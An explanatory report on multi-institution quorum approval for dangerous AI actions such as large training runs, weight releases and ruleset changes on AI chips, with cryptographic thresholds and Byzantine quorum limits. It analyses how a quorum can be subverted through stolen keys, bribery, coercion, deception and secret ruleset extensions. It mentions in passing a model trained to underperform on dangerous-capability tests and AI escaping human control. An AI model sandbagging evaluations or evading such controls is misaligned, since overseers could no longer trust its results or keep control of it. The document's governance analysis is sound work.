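# How a quorum of compromised institutions could authorise catastrophic AI action

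## What does it mean for a quorum of institutions to authorise an AI action?

Quorum authorisation requires several independent institutions to approve a dangerous action before it can happen. Organisations already apply the same principle to large payments and the handling of nuclear weapons, though the approvers are usually individual people. Some researchers have proposed it for the most serious decisions about advanced AI, although no such quorum governs the most capable AI systems today. Its appeal is that no single government, company or official could take such a decision alone. However, the requirement is only for a number of approvals, so it can be met even when institutions approve for bad reasons.

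Suppose that seven institutions jointly control whether a company may release an AI system that could help its users build biological weapons. Any five can permit the release by signing a request, and five signatures arrive. A thief made the first with a copied key. An official at the second institution took a bribe. The third institution has, over some years, come to see most questions as the company does. The fourth signed after a government threatened to arrest its staff, and the fifth relied on a falsified safety report. The computer guarding the AI system verifies five valid signatures from five different institutions and releases the system, exactly as its rules require.

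A *member* is an institution whose approval counts. The *threshold* is the number of approvals needed. In a "k-of-n" scheme, any k of the n members can authorise an action, so the scheme above is five-of-seven. A *quorum* is any group of members large enough to authorise an action (not the minimum attendance at a meeting, as in a parliament). A *blocking group* is any group of members large enough to prevent authorisation by refusing. Its smallest size is n − k + 1, which is three in a five-of-seven scheme, because if three members refuse, only four are left to approve. The *executor* is the person, machine or chip that checks the approvals and then carries out the action, without judging whether the action is wise.

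### Signatures and thresholds

Digital signatures let the executor check that an approval really came from a member. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how they work in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023). Each signer holds a pair of matching keys, which are in effect very large numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret and can publish the public key. To sign a document, the signer's computer condenses it into a short digest, then combines the digest with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits both the document and the signer. If somebody alters the document afterwards, the check fails.

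A valid signature is strong evidence only that whoever controlled a particular private key signed a particular text. NIST adds that the system depends on signatories keeping their private keys secret, since someone who steals a key can produce signatures that no check can distinguish from the owner's.

The simplest k-of-n scheme counts separate signatures. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026), a draft specification for approving actions by autonomous AI systems, sets out what a careful executor would check before counting. Every signature must be valid and refer to the same action. Every signer must appear on an agreed list, and no person or key may count twice. The signatures must also fall within a set period, 15 minutes by default. If any check fails, or the executor cannot read some part of the request, it refuses. The scheme is meant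 for individual people, but a quorum of institutions would need much the same checks, though seven institutions deciding something grave would need far longer than 15 minutes.

Another approach splits one key among the members, so that the key itself is usable only when enough of them cooperate. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to do this with school algebra. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general k points determine a curve of the form

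q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹.

The secret is a₀, the value of the curve at x = 0. The other coefficients are random, and each member receives one point on the curve. Any k members can pool their points to work out the curve and find the secret. With only k − 1 points, every possible value of the secret remains equally likely, provided the arithmetic is done modulo a prime number, so that values wrap around like hours on a clock. In a five-of-seven scheme, each member would hold one point on a fourth-degree curve.

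Shamir gives the example of a company that requires three executives to sign each cheque, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. He also points out that the choice of k and n determines how large a majority must be to act and how large a minority must be to block action, and that giving every member a veto can paralyse the group.

Porechna (2026), in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures*, separates who approved an action from whether enough parties approved it. A check that counts signatures covers both, but an attacker who steals the threshold number of signing keys passes it. Porechna therefore proposes requiring a second proof, computed from split secrets that members can store apart from their signing keys. This would stop a thief who had taken only the signing keys, but it would do little about a bribed member, who would supply both proofs. As Schrock points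 out, reassembling a split key also proves only that somebody combined enough pieces, not that several different people reviewed the action.

### The nuclear ancestors

Requiring more than one person's approval is a much older idea than AI governance, and its best-known use is with nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* calls the two-person rule the most important part of procedural security. The rule requires at least two cleared people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised. In missile silos, the layout helps enforce the rule. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) describes launch keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both in time.

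A permissive action link is a lock on the weapon itself, which prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) committed the United States to buying such locks for all the nuclear weapons it had placed with NATO commands, in American as well as allied hands. An attached memo by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, listed four things a lock might achieve, in rising order of technical difficulty:

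- stopping a lone psychotic individual
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces during a crisis or in battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force

Wiesner thought existing measures had met the first aim at least in part, and that the last would need further development, including weapons that destroyed themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock. He also noted that any level of command could hold the code, down to the American custodian on site. So whether a lock spreads control among several people depends on who holds the code.

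*How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990), written at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describes k-of-n schemes as a natural generalisation of the two-person rule. It also describes a hypothetical treaty under which an action needs two approvals from a Russian team and two from an American team. Extra approvals from one team cannot replace a missing approval from the other. A plain k-of-n scheme lacks this protection because any k members can approve the action, whichever team they are on.

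*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) cites permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for shared control over AI. They are only a partial precedent. The Department of Defense describes the President as the sole authority for using American nuclear weapons. The locks and the two-person rule stop people further down from acting without an order, but they don't require anyone else to approve the order itself. A quorum over AI would require several members to approve the decision. They would have to judge whether the action is a good idea as well as whether the order is genuine, which is harder than noticing a colleague's mistake in a routine task.

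### The actions at stake

A procedure this heavy makes sense only for rare and very consequential decisions. Five kinds of action come up most naturally.

- **Starting a very risky training run.** Training is the computation that produces an AI model, and the largest runs need thousands of specialised chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that would begin such work only once several parties had signed it. The fear is that the resulting system could escape human control.
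- **Removing safeguards**, meaning the restrictions that stop a model from helping with, say, a biological or cyber attack.
- **Releasing a model's weights.** The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever has them can run the model and alter it. Nobody can recall the copies once they are public.
- **Giving an AI system control of weapons or infrastructure.** Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, warn that in a military setting even a momentary loss of control may be catastrophic.
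- **Repealing a restriction.** Petrie and colleagues propose AI chips that automatically enforce a *ruleset*, a body of rules that stays in force until authorised parties change it. Those parties could range from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

Repealing a rule may be the most dangerous of these, though it looks the least dramatic because nothing terrible need happen on the day of the vote. One approval would permit everything the rule had prevented, with no further vote on each case. If the ruleset also governed the voting, the same approval could lower the threshold for later votes.

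### How a member can be compromised

A *compromised member* is one whose approval no longer reflects its own informed judgement. The five signatures in the opening example show five ways this can happen, which differ in what the member knows and whether it acts freely.

If someone uses an institution's stolen key to approve an action, the institution has made no decision. Its leaders may firmly oppose the action and learn only afterwards that it was approved in their name.

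Corruption means that someone with authority over the member's approval trades that approval for money or another private benefit. Because an institution can only sign through people, a briber may need to win over only the handful of officials who control the key. An institution with thousands of honest employees might therefore still be cheap to corrupt.

Capture is slower and harder to recognise. A member gradually comes to serve a party it ought to be checking, perhaps because its staff come from that party or its budget depends on it. Sastry and colleagues worry that companies and other powerful actors would try to capture whatever authority controls AI computing power. The officials of a captured institution may be sincere, so it is hard to say exactly when capture has occurred.

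A coerced member knows what it is approving and would refuse if it could, but its signature looks the same as one given freely. The threat might target an official's family or a whole country's trade.

A deceived member acts freely and in good faith, but on false information. Schrock describes one version, in which whoever collects the signatures gives different approvers different accounts of the action. Falsified test results would also work. Members are vulnerable partly because they cannot see everything, and the less they can check, the more they must trust the party asking for approval. Sastry and colleagues note that voters need to know the relevant features of a training run, but that some of its details may be too commercially or personally sensitive to share.

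Schrock acknowledges that requiring several approvers protects against a single stolen key or a single coerced approver, but not against collusion among the required number or simultaneous coercion of a full quorum. In those cases the signatures still show afterwards whose keys approved what, which may deter some people but is little help once an irreversible action has been taken.

### Corrupt approval, honest mistakes and wrongful refusal

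A *corrupt approval* is valid under the rules but would have fallen short of the threshold without the approvals of compromised members. With a threshold of five, an approval is corrupt if four members approve on their own judgement and the fifth was bribed. If six approve and only one was bribed, the approval is not corrupt, because the five untainted approvals still meet the threshold. The number of compromised members needed for a corrupt approval therefore depends on how many others are already willing to approve, and can be as few as one.

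An honest mistake can do just as much damage. Five members under no pressure might study the best available evidence and still approve a training run that ends in disaster. A mistake differs from deception in where the false belief came from. Members who relied on a safety test with a flaw nobody knew about made a mistake, but they were deceived if the developer had trained its model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities. Carelessness falls somewhere in between, because a member that signs without reading has not been compromised in the sense used here but is very easy to deceive.

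Wrongful refusal is the opposite failure, in which a blocking group stops something that ought to happen, such as the repair of a defective safety rule. In a five-of-seven scheme, any three members could cause it, whether they are compromised or honest but overcautious. Sastry and colleagues observe that in other fields, giving many parties a veto has blocked progress towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve. Raising the threshold makes corrupt approval harder but wrongful refusal easier, so the two need to be considered together.

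### Seven members, five signatures

Who the seven members are matters as much as how many there are. Suppose three members, A1, A2 and A3, belong to an allied bloc of states, and two, B1 and B2, belong to a rival bloc. The other two, C and D, are independent of both blocs and of each other. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers a similar split between blocs when it discusses AI hardware for blocs that distrust each other.

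Any five of the seven members can authorise an action, which makes 21 possible groups. Bloc A cannot approve anything alone, but its three members can block any action by refusing together. Bloc B has only two members and needs C or D to help it block. Even with both C and D, B has only four votes and needs a fifth from bloc A. Bloc A can override B's objections only by winning over both C and D.

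This makes C and D very important in any dispute between the blocs, and so the obvious targets for a bribe or a threat. A1, A2 and A3 count as three separate judgements, but if they take their intelligence from the same agency or use the same AI model to assess requests, one error or one successful deception could sway all three. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that the number of checks provides little assurance when they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption. Such a shared weakness is a *common cause*, and it can affect members of different blocs. If all seven members kept their keys in the same make of secure device, one flaw in it could expose A, B, C and D together.

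## Who has proposed such quorums for AI, and does any exist?

Researchers have proposed joint approval for large training runs, for changes to the rules that AI chips enforce, and for individual actions by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). No working version for institutions is known. Unlike the five-of-seven scheme described above, proposals whose members are states or other institutions usually require every member to approve. Lower thresholds appear mostly in schemes whose members are individual people.

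Five proposals are detailed enough to compare. Sastry and colleagues, Aarne and Petrie, and Schrock each made one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) gives a mathematical model of how the people affected by an AI agent could decide whether it keeps running.

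| Proposal | Who approves | What they approve | Executor | What happens without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sastry and colleagues | Every member, for example regulators and auditors | A risky training run or other large computation | The AI chips | The computation does not start |
| Scher and colleagues | Inspectors from both the United States and China | A medium-sized training run | The operator of the training facility | The run does not start |
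| Aarne and Petrie | Every member, probably major states or blocs | A new ruleset for AI chips | A second processor sealed in with each chip | The old ruleset expires and the chips lock, unless a majority extends it |
| Schrock | A set number of named people | One action by an AI agent | The software that would perform the action | The software refuses |
| Chandra and colleagues | People affected by an AI agent | The agent's computing budget for a fixed period | A chip that obeys signed licences | The agent stops when its licence runs out |

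### Joint control over training runs

Sastry and colleagues describe the chips mentioned earlier, which need signatures before starting a large computation, as a shared "start switch". The signatories might be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Sastry and colleagues also mention digital votes and vetoes, which would allow a lower threshold, but the only mechanism they specify requires all the parties to sign.

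They call the idea speculative and think that only extreme circumstances might justify it. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing somebody that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, might ease the conflict between informing the members and protecting a company's secrets. For example, a developer might prove that a training run stays below a certain size without handing over its code. But the method works only for precisely defined statements. The members most need to know whether the resulting system will stay under human control, and nobody can yet put that in a form a computer could check.

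Scher and colleagues give the job to human inspectors. Their treaty limits training runs by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. It does not restrict runs below 10²² FLOP, requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and bans anything larger. These limits are low enough that a new run the size of DeepSeek-R1's would be illegal. That model, a prominent Chinese one from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

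A government would have to report each medium-sized training run to a technical body in advance and supply all the training code and data. On-site inspectors from the United States and China would check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Both countries' inspectors would have to approve in writing before training starts (a two-of-two scheme), and either side could refuse or demand changes.

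The treaty is less strict about some larger runs. The technical body can grant exceptions, including for runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, for activities that its director-general considers safe, such as safety tests or medical technology. Neither country has to sign an exception, though either can veto it. The draft leaves unclear whether inspectors would still have to approve each run that an exception covers. If not, a very large run could go ahead on one official's judgement unless a country vetoed the exception. A deceiver could then get a dangerous run allowed by keeping both governments from noticing a problem, which is probably easier than persuading both to sign. The director-general can also change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it.

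Requiring approval before training is a fairly common idea, but it doesn't always involve a quorum. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, including the one by Scher and colleagues. Four would require an authority's approval before training, and seven would send inspectors to data centres. The approval would come from a quorum only if several independent members made the authority's decision. Koopmanschap and Barten studied technical enforcement, not institutional design, so their comparison doesn't show how many of the four would use a quorum.

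### Rulesets that expire

The most developed design for institutions puts the executor inside the hardware. Petrie and colleagues propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this processor, so it can measure what the chip is doing and block forbidden work. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The protection has to be this strong because the chip may be in a building owned by the government that the device is meant to restrain.

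Such chips could demand several states' approval for each large training run. Aarne and Petrie concentrate on a different arrangement, in which the members approve a ruleset and the chips then apply it to every computation. Their basic version works as follows:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer stores the members' public keys in the guarantee processor. The members would probably be a few major states or blocs, and smaller states could share one place.
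2. To change the rules, the members agree on an update to the guarantee processor's built-in software, and every member signs it.
3. The update carries its own expiry date, for example three months ahead, and a clock in the device keeps track. The first updates might last only a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly.
4. Before that date, the chip's owner installs the next update. The device would ideally refuse to go back to an earlier one.
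5. If the members can't agree on a new update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can sign an extension of the current one.
6. With neither an update nor an extension, the chip locks. Later versions might instead fall back on a baseline ruleset that allows only certain uses, such as small computations.

The expiry date stops owners from keeping an old, more permissive ruleset indefinitely. But an expiry date alone would let any member shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie worry in particular about a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because it could withhold its signature to disable its rivals' chips while its own kept working. The option of an extension removes this threat.

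The extension also gives the scheme a second, lower threshold. With five members, a new ruleset needs all five signatures, but keeping the old one needs only three. Suppose researchers discover a serious danger in a training method that the current ruleset permits. One compromised member could block a new restriction, and three could keep the old ruleset in force, so the method would stay approved even if the other two members objected.

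Requiring unanimity therefore lets the most cautious member prevail when members are approving a training run, as in the proposals by Sastry and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues, because one refusal stops the run. But if members are approving a restriction, one refusal blocks it, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the member most willing to take risks would then largely determine how much risk the whole system tolerates.

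Members could also cheat through extensions. All of them might sign a stricter ruleset, after which some secretly extend the old one and keep using it in their own data centres. Chips running the old ruleset could not detect that a newer one existed. If one signature were enough for an extension, any member could do this alone. Requiring more signatures makes this harder but gives more power to members who refuse to sign. With three members and a majority rule, for instance, two could withhold an extension and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each member's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, which might prevent a member from approving two conflicting versions. They leave the details to future research.

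Aarne and Petrie also consider an ordinary k-of-n vote, in which states could hold different numbers of votes and a large multinational company might bargain for a vote of its own. They expect major states to resist this unless each has enough votes to block a change alone, because the others could otherwise pass a rule that slowed down, for example, a type of chip that one country depends on. A baseline ruleset might make a lost vote easier to accept, because a state that disliked the new rules could fall back on it. But the baseline would be very hard to build into early versions, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being shut out of the most advanced research indefinitely. A five-of-seven scheme with equal votes may therefore be harder to negotiate than a unanimous one, at least among great powers.

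Another option in the same design has a threshold of one. A chip could require a regularly renewed operating licence, which any one of several major states could grant. This is meant to protect owners, since nobody could switch off a country's chips unless all those states refused to license them. However, a single compromised state could also keep a dangerous system running.

### Approval by individual people

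Schrock's specification is closer to working software, but it addresses an easier problem. It is for organisations that let AI agents take serious or irreversible actions, such as moving large sums of money. An organisation lists the people who may approve an action and the role of each. In Schrock's example, the roles are programme officer, authorising official and inspector general. The organisation can accept approval from any k people on the list, or it can require them to sign in a fixed order. An ordered two-of-three rule accepts only the first two people on the list, rather than any two.

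In the strongest version of the ordered rule, each person signs a digest of the previous person's completed signature, which shows that the earlier signature already existed. Before September 2026, the specification linked only the texts to be signed, so someone could prepare all the texts in advance, collect the signatures in reverse order and still pass the check. Schrock found and repaired this flaw.

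The specification is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The task force has not adopted the draft, which expires in March 2027 unless Schrock renews it. Software for checking approvals exists in three programming languages. Schrock acknowledges that because one team wrote all three versions, their agreement is weak evidence that the rules are clear enough for others to implement. The scheme also assumes that the executor can get the list of approvers from a source it trusts. A company can usually arrange that, but rival states would first have to agree on who keeps the list, since anyone who can add names to it could add enough of their own approvers to form a quorum.

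Others use the word "quorum" for quite different things. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), the voters are themselves AI systems, which check proposed changes to computer infrastructure. Chandra and colleagues use it for a minimum level of public support. In their model, people who benefit from an AI agent pledge units of a special currency in favour of letting it run, and people whom it harms pledge against. A formula then converts the pledges x₁, x₂, …, xₘ on each side into a measure of support:

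S = (√x₁ + √x₂ + … + √xₘ)².

The square roots give extra weight to having many supporters. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, five people who each pledge 4 units produce a support of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who pledges 36 units produces a support of 36. The five win even though they pledged only 20 units in total. The agent may run if the support in its favour exceeds the opposition by a set margin and reaches a fixed minimum, which is the quorum. The margin can be larger for starting an agent than for letting it continue. If the agent passes, a signed licence sets how much computing the chip may do before the next vote.

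Unlike a k-of-n threshold, this quorum doesn't guarantee that several people agreed. One person could also produce a support of 100 by pledging 100 units, or by dividing 20 units among five false identities. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents false identities. They also point out that real authority lies with whoever holds the key that signs the licences. That might be a regulator or a group of representatives who must act together, so a conventional quorum could reappear there, with all its usual weaknesses. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harms from the model. For those, a separately certified safety limit overrides the vote, so the model doesn't offer a way to make decisions about catastrophic action.

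### What engineers have built

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assesses 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware and rates how close each is to use. Multiparty cryptographic control of training runs received the lowest rating, "speculative", meaning a concept with no clear route to implementation. The category includes the proposal by Sastry and colleagues and a similar one in which all the parties to an agreement would approve large runs cryptographically. Nobody had built a prototype as of April 2026, and it appears that nobody had done so by December. Ansari lists basic questions that remain open, including how to manage the keys, how to choose the members and what to do when a member fails to respond.

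The main obstacle is building an executor that obeys the quorum even when its owner wants it to do otherwise. The cryptography is easier, since digital signatures and secret splitting are decades old. Ansari rates the guarantee processor as plausible but in need of research and development, one step above joint control of training. Chandra and colleagues write as though such hardware had reached the prototype stage, but their source for the guarantee processor is a design by Petrie and colleagues, who say that several technical problems still need solving.

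Some of the parts already exist. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can check that its built-in software carries a valid signature and prove to a remote computer which software it is running. Nvidia developed these features to protect customers' data in shared data centres. Resisting a government that has physical possession of the chip is much harder, and Ansari considers the remaining gap substantial, though narrowing. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop reliable controls on the chips themselves, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread.

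In the meantime, a quorum built into new chips would not control older ones, and nobody has a full list of where those are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, had traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total, although it was looking only for large facilities. A state with enough chips outside the quorum's control might be able to avoid the quorum without compromising any of its members.

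Approval under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would depend much less on new technology. Ansari rates on-site inspection as usable today, and two inspectors could form a two-of-two quorum by signing on paper as soon as their governments agreed to let them. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### The institutional position in late 2026

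As Ansari describes them, neither the European Union's AI Act nor Britain's arrangement for testing models requires several independent institutions to jointly approve a training run or a release. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP to assess serious risks and report incidents, among other duties. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers.

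The broadest international initiative of the autumn has no collective decision rule either. On 21 September 2026, more than 20 political leaders backed a joint statement, published by Finland's presidential office as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders asked UN members to consider an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene countries when AI systems reach certain capability levels. The statement does not give those countries a vote on what happens next. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify which capabilities would trigger a meeting.

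Neither the United States nor China signed it, although any quorum over the most advanced AI would probably need both. Their officials had met the day before and discussed creating a channel for communicating about AI concerns, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that they also pledged further talks on AI safety. Such a channel would let each government warn the other about a dangerous training run, but it would not give either a say in whether the run went ahead. Two days later, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

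## How many compromised members can a quorum withstand?

The number depends on what the compromised members are trying to do. If an action needs approval from five of seven members, four compromised members cannot authorise it by themselves, but three can block every action or get two contradictory orders approved at once. These figures come from counting, so they apply equally to states, companies and computers.

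### Three limits

Let f be the number of compromised members, and assume the worst case, in which they all work together.

If an action needs k approvals, compromised members can authorise it on their own only when there are at least k of them. A five-of-seven quorum can therefore withstand four compromised members, provided every honest member refuses. If some honest members approve, fewer compromised members are needed, and in a close decision one may be enough.

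Compromised members can block an action more easily than they can authorise one. If k of n members must approve and f are compromised, the honest members can approve an action by themselves only if n − f ≥ k. With seven members and a threshold of five, f can be at most two. A member that has gone offline or lost its key also counts towards f, because the executor receives no signature from it. In the seven-member quorum, two absent members and one hostile one would therefore be enough to block every action.

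The last limit concerns conflicting approvals. Suppose one order requires AI chips to stop all training above a certain size and another requires them to continue. An honest member signs at most one of the two. Each order needs k signatures from the same n members, so at least 2k − n members must sign both for both to be approved. If 2k − n > f, at least one of those members would have to be honest, so the two orders cannot both be approved. In a five-of-seven scheme, at least three members would have to sign both, so the scheme withstands two compromised members.

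Three compromised members are enough to break a five-of-seven quorum. If A1, A2 and A3 are compromised, they can sign one order with B1 and B2 and the opposite order with C and D. Each order then has five valid signatures, even though all four honest members have followed the rules.

With seven members, the fewest compromised members that can do each kind of damage are as follows:

| Threshold | Authorise alone | Block everything | Produce conflicting approvals |
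|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 |

The zero means that two separate groups of three could approve opposite things through honest disagreement alone. A bare majority is only slightly better. *Governable AI* (2025) proposes a module that loads rules for an AI system only after M of N authorised people have signed them, and suggests voting by parliamentary majority as one use. With seven voters and a threshold of four, one person who signed two contradictory sets of rules could help make both valid. The module would then need some other way to tell which set was current.

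How a member was compromised also affects which limits it counts towards. A bribed or coerced member can wrongly approve an action, block one, or sign two contradictory orders. Someone who copies a member's key can approve actions and sign contradictory orders, but can't block, because the real owner can still sign. A deceived member may approve or refuse wrongly, but probably won't sign contradictory orders if it keeps proper records.

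### Why withstanding two takes seven

A designer would usually want the scheme to withstand the same number of compromised members in all three respects. To prevent blocking, k can be at most n − f. To prevent conflicting approvals, 2k must be greater than n + f. Together these give

n + f < 2k ≤ 2(n − f),

which simplifies to n > 3f, or n ≥ 3f + 1. The limit on authorising alone then takes care of itself. Since n is at least k, 2k > n + f implies 2k > k + f, and so k > f.

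Withstanding two compromised members therefore takes at least seven members in total, and withstanding three takes at least ten. For n members, of whom f are compromised, the lowest threshold that works is (n + f + 1)/2, rounded up. With seven members and two compromised, that is five. Five is also the highest threshold that two members cannot block, so it is the only one that works.

This result is well known in computer science. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, studied groups of servers that keep copies of the same data. In a "Byzantine" fault, a server may do anything, including lie and collude, rather than simply stop. Malkhi and Reiter require any two quorums to share at least one correct server, and some quorum to consist entirely of correct servers. Both conditions can hold only if n > 3f. This assumes that the data carry digital signatures, so that a faulty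 server can withhold a record but cannot forge one. Without signatures, the correct servers in the overlap must outnumber the faulty ones, which raises the requirement to n > 4f, or at least nine servers to withstand two faulty ones.

This rule remains standard, and *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN* (Gnan, Kapitza and Berger, 2026) describes 2f + 1 approvals out of 3f + 1 servers as the most widely used arrangement. The paper also addresses a problem that an AI quorum would face if it changed its threshold. Suppose a quorum of seven requires five signatures, and a request fails with four. If the members later lower the threshold to four, an executor that checks the old request against the new rule will accept it. Gnan and colleagues avoid this by tying each approval to the rules in force when the members gave it.

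The theory has a narrower purpose than AI governance, however. It shows how to keep servers consistent with one another, not how to judge whether their decisions are good. Seven institutions could satisfy both of Malkhi and Reiter's conditions and still agree to a catastrophic action.

### Members that fail together

Counting to f treats the members as interchangeable, as though any two were as likely to fail together as any other two. Malkhi and Reiter also cover the more realistic case. Instead of choosing a number, the designer lists the *fail-prone sets*, which are the largest groups that might fail at the same time. Servers under the same administrator could form one set, because an intruder who captures one may capture the rest. Servers with identical hardware and software could form another. The two conditions then become:

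- The overlap between two quorums must never lie entirely inside one fail-prone set.
- For every fail-prone set, there must be a quorum that avoids it completely.

Both can hold only if no three fail-prone sets together contain all the members. Suppose three such sets, X, Y and Z, did contain everyone. One quorum has to avoid X and another has to avoid Y. Any member of both quorums is outside X and Y, so it must belong to Z. If Z fails, every member in the overlap is compromised, and the two quorums can approve opposite things.

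In the seven-member example, suppose each bloc might fail as a whole, while C and D would fail only separately. The fail-prone sets are {A1, A2, A3}, {B1, B2}, {C} and {D}. A plain five-of-seven rule is inadequate, because bloc A alone has the three members needed to block approval or produce conflicting approvals. But no three of these sets together contain all seven members, so a rule that took account of blocs could still work.

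Now suppose C and D turn out to keep their keys in devices from the same supplier. That makes {C, D} a fail-prone set. The two blocs and {C, D} together include all seven members, so no rule for these members can meet both conditions, even though nobody has been compromised yet.

A list that omits a shared supplier gives false confidence, and Malkhi and Reiter point out that revealing the failures a system is designed for also reveals the ones it is vulnerable to. Rival states might not agree on a list, because each would have its own suspicions about who might collude. Cachin and Tackmann (2019), in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*, showed how each participant could use its own list, provided that the lists are compatible. But Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry all the way down*, proved that whenever separate lists make consensus possible, a suitable common list does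 too. States that need to settle on one ruleset would therefore gain no extra protection by keeping separate lists.

### Secret extensions

These limits help to measure a weak point in Aarne and Petrie's chip design, which requires every member to sign a new ruleset but lets fewer members extend the old one. Members can issue conflicting approvals by signing a new restriction while secretly extending the old rules.

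Suppose an extension needs signatures from e of the n members. All n members signed the restriction, so everyone who signs the extension has signed both, and a secret extension therefore takes e compromised members. Holding the system hostage, by refusing both a new ruleset and an extension until the others make concessions, takes n − e + 1. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so each extra signature required means that a secret extension takes one more compromised member and hostage-taking takes one fewer. With five members and a majority rule, both numbers are three.

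A quorum withstands fewer compromised members if new rulesets do not need unanimity either. The smallest possible overlap between the signers of a new ruleset and the signers of an extension is then k + e − n. With seven members (n), five signatures needed for a new ruleset (k) and four for an extension (e), two compromised members are enough to get both signed. They could sign the restriction with three honest members, then tell the other two that negotiations had failed and ask them to help extend the old rules. If the restriction needed all seven signatures, this would take four compromised members.

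Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could prove remotely which ruleset they are running, but a state might claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit when they were in a secret data centre. Preventing chips from returning to older rules would not fully solve the problem, since a state could delay installing the new rules until everyone else had done so.

The idea of a signing device that numbers everything it signs has a close parallel in computing. If no member can sign two conflicting documents, any overlap between quorums is enough, even if it contains only compromised members. The condition 2k > n + f relaxes to 2k > n, and the number of members needed falls from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (2023) reviews several systems that achieve this with tamper-resistant counters. *uBFT* (2022) makes explicit that everyone must then trust that one part of the system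 may stop working but will never act maliciously.

The counters have another drawback for AI, because they allow a smaller quorum. Withstanding two compromised members would take five institutions instead of seven, with a threshold of three instead of five. Three compromised members could then authorise a catastrophic action by themselves. The counters protect against contradictory approvals, but a single corrupt approval is the greater danger here.

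Double signing leaves evidence, because anyone who obtains both approvals in a five-of-seven scheme can name at least three members whose keys signed both. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *BFT Protocol Forensics* that some widely used protocols can identify as many culprits after more complicated attacks, as long as no more than four of the seven members are faulty. Identifying the culprits requires approvals that show who signed, which rules out methods that merge the signatures into one anonymous result. A secret extension might also stay hidden in the data centre that uses it, so that nobody outside could compare the two approvals.

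### Unanimity or k of n

Aarne and Petrie favour unanimity for new rulesets mainly because it protects against abuse. No group of states can impose a rule on another major state, so any new rule reflects a real consensus about the risks. Adding more members, and more varied ones, strengthens this protection but slows decisions, a serious drawback when the technology changes as quickly as AI does.

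The power to refuse is most dangerous when held by a state that has secretly freed its own chips from the rules. Extensions stop that state from shutting down everyone else's chips, but it can still keep them bound by the old ruleset by refusing to sign any change. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of falling so far behind such a state could make the agreement unacceptable to important states. Under a five-of-seven rule, one state could not block the change alone.

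Under a k-of-n voting rule, the others could collude against one state because of a political quarrel, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. This is why major states would want enough votes to block new rules alone. Aarne and Petrie put that number at n − k, which is one too few. Malkhi, Reiter and Wool's *The Load and Availability of Byzantine Quorum Systems* gives the size of the smallest blocking group as n − k + 1, in different notation. If a rule needs five of seven votes to pass, the other five could still outvote a state that had bargained for two, so it would need three.

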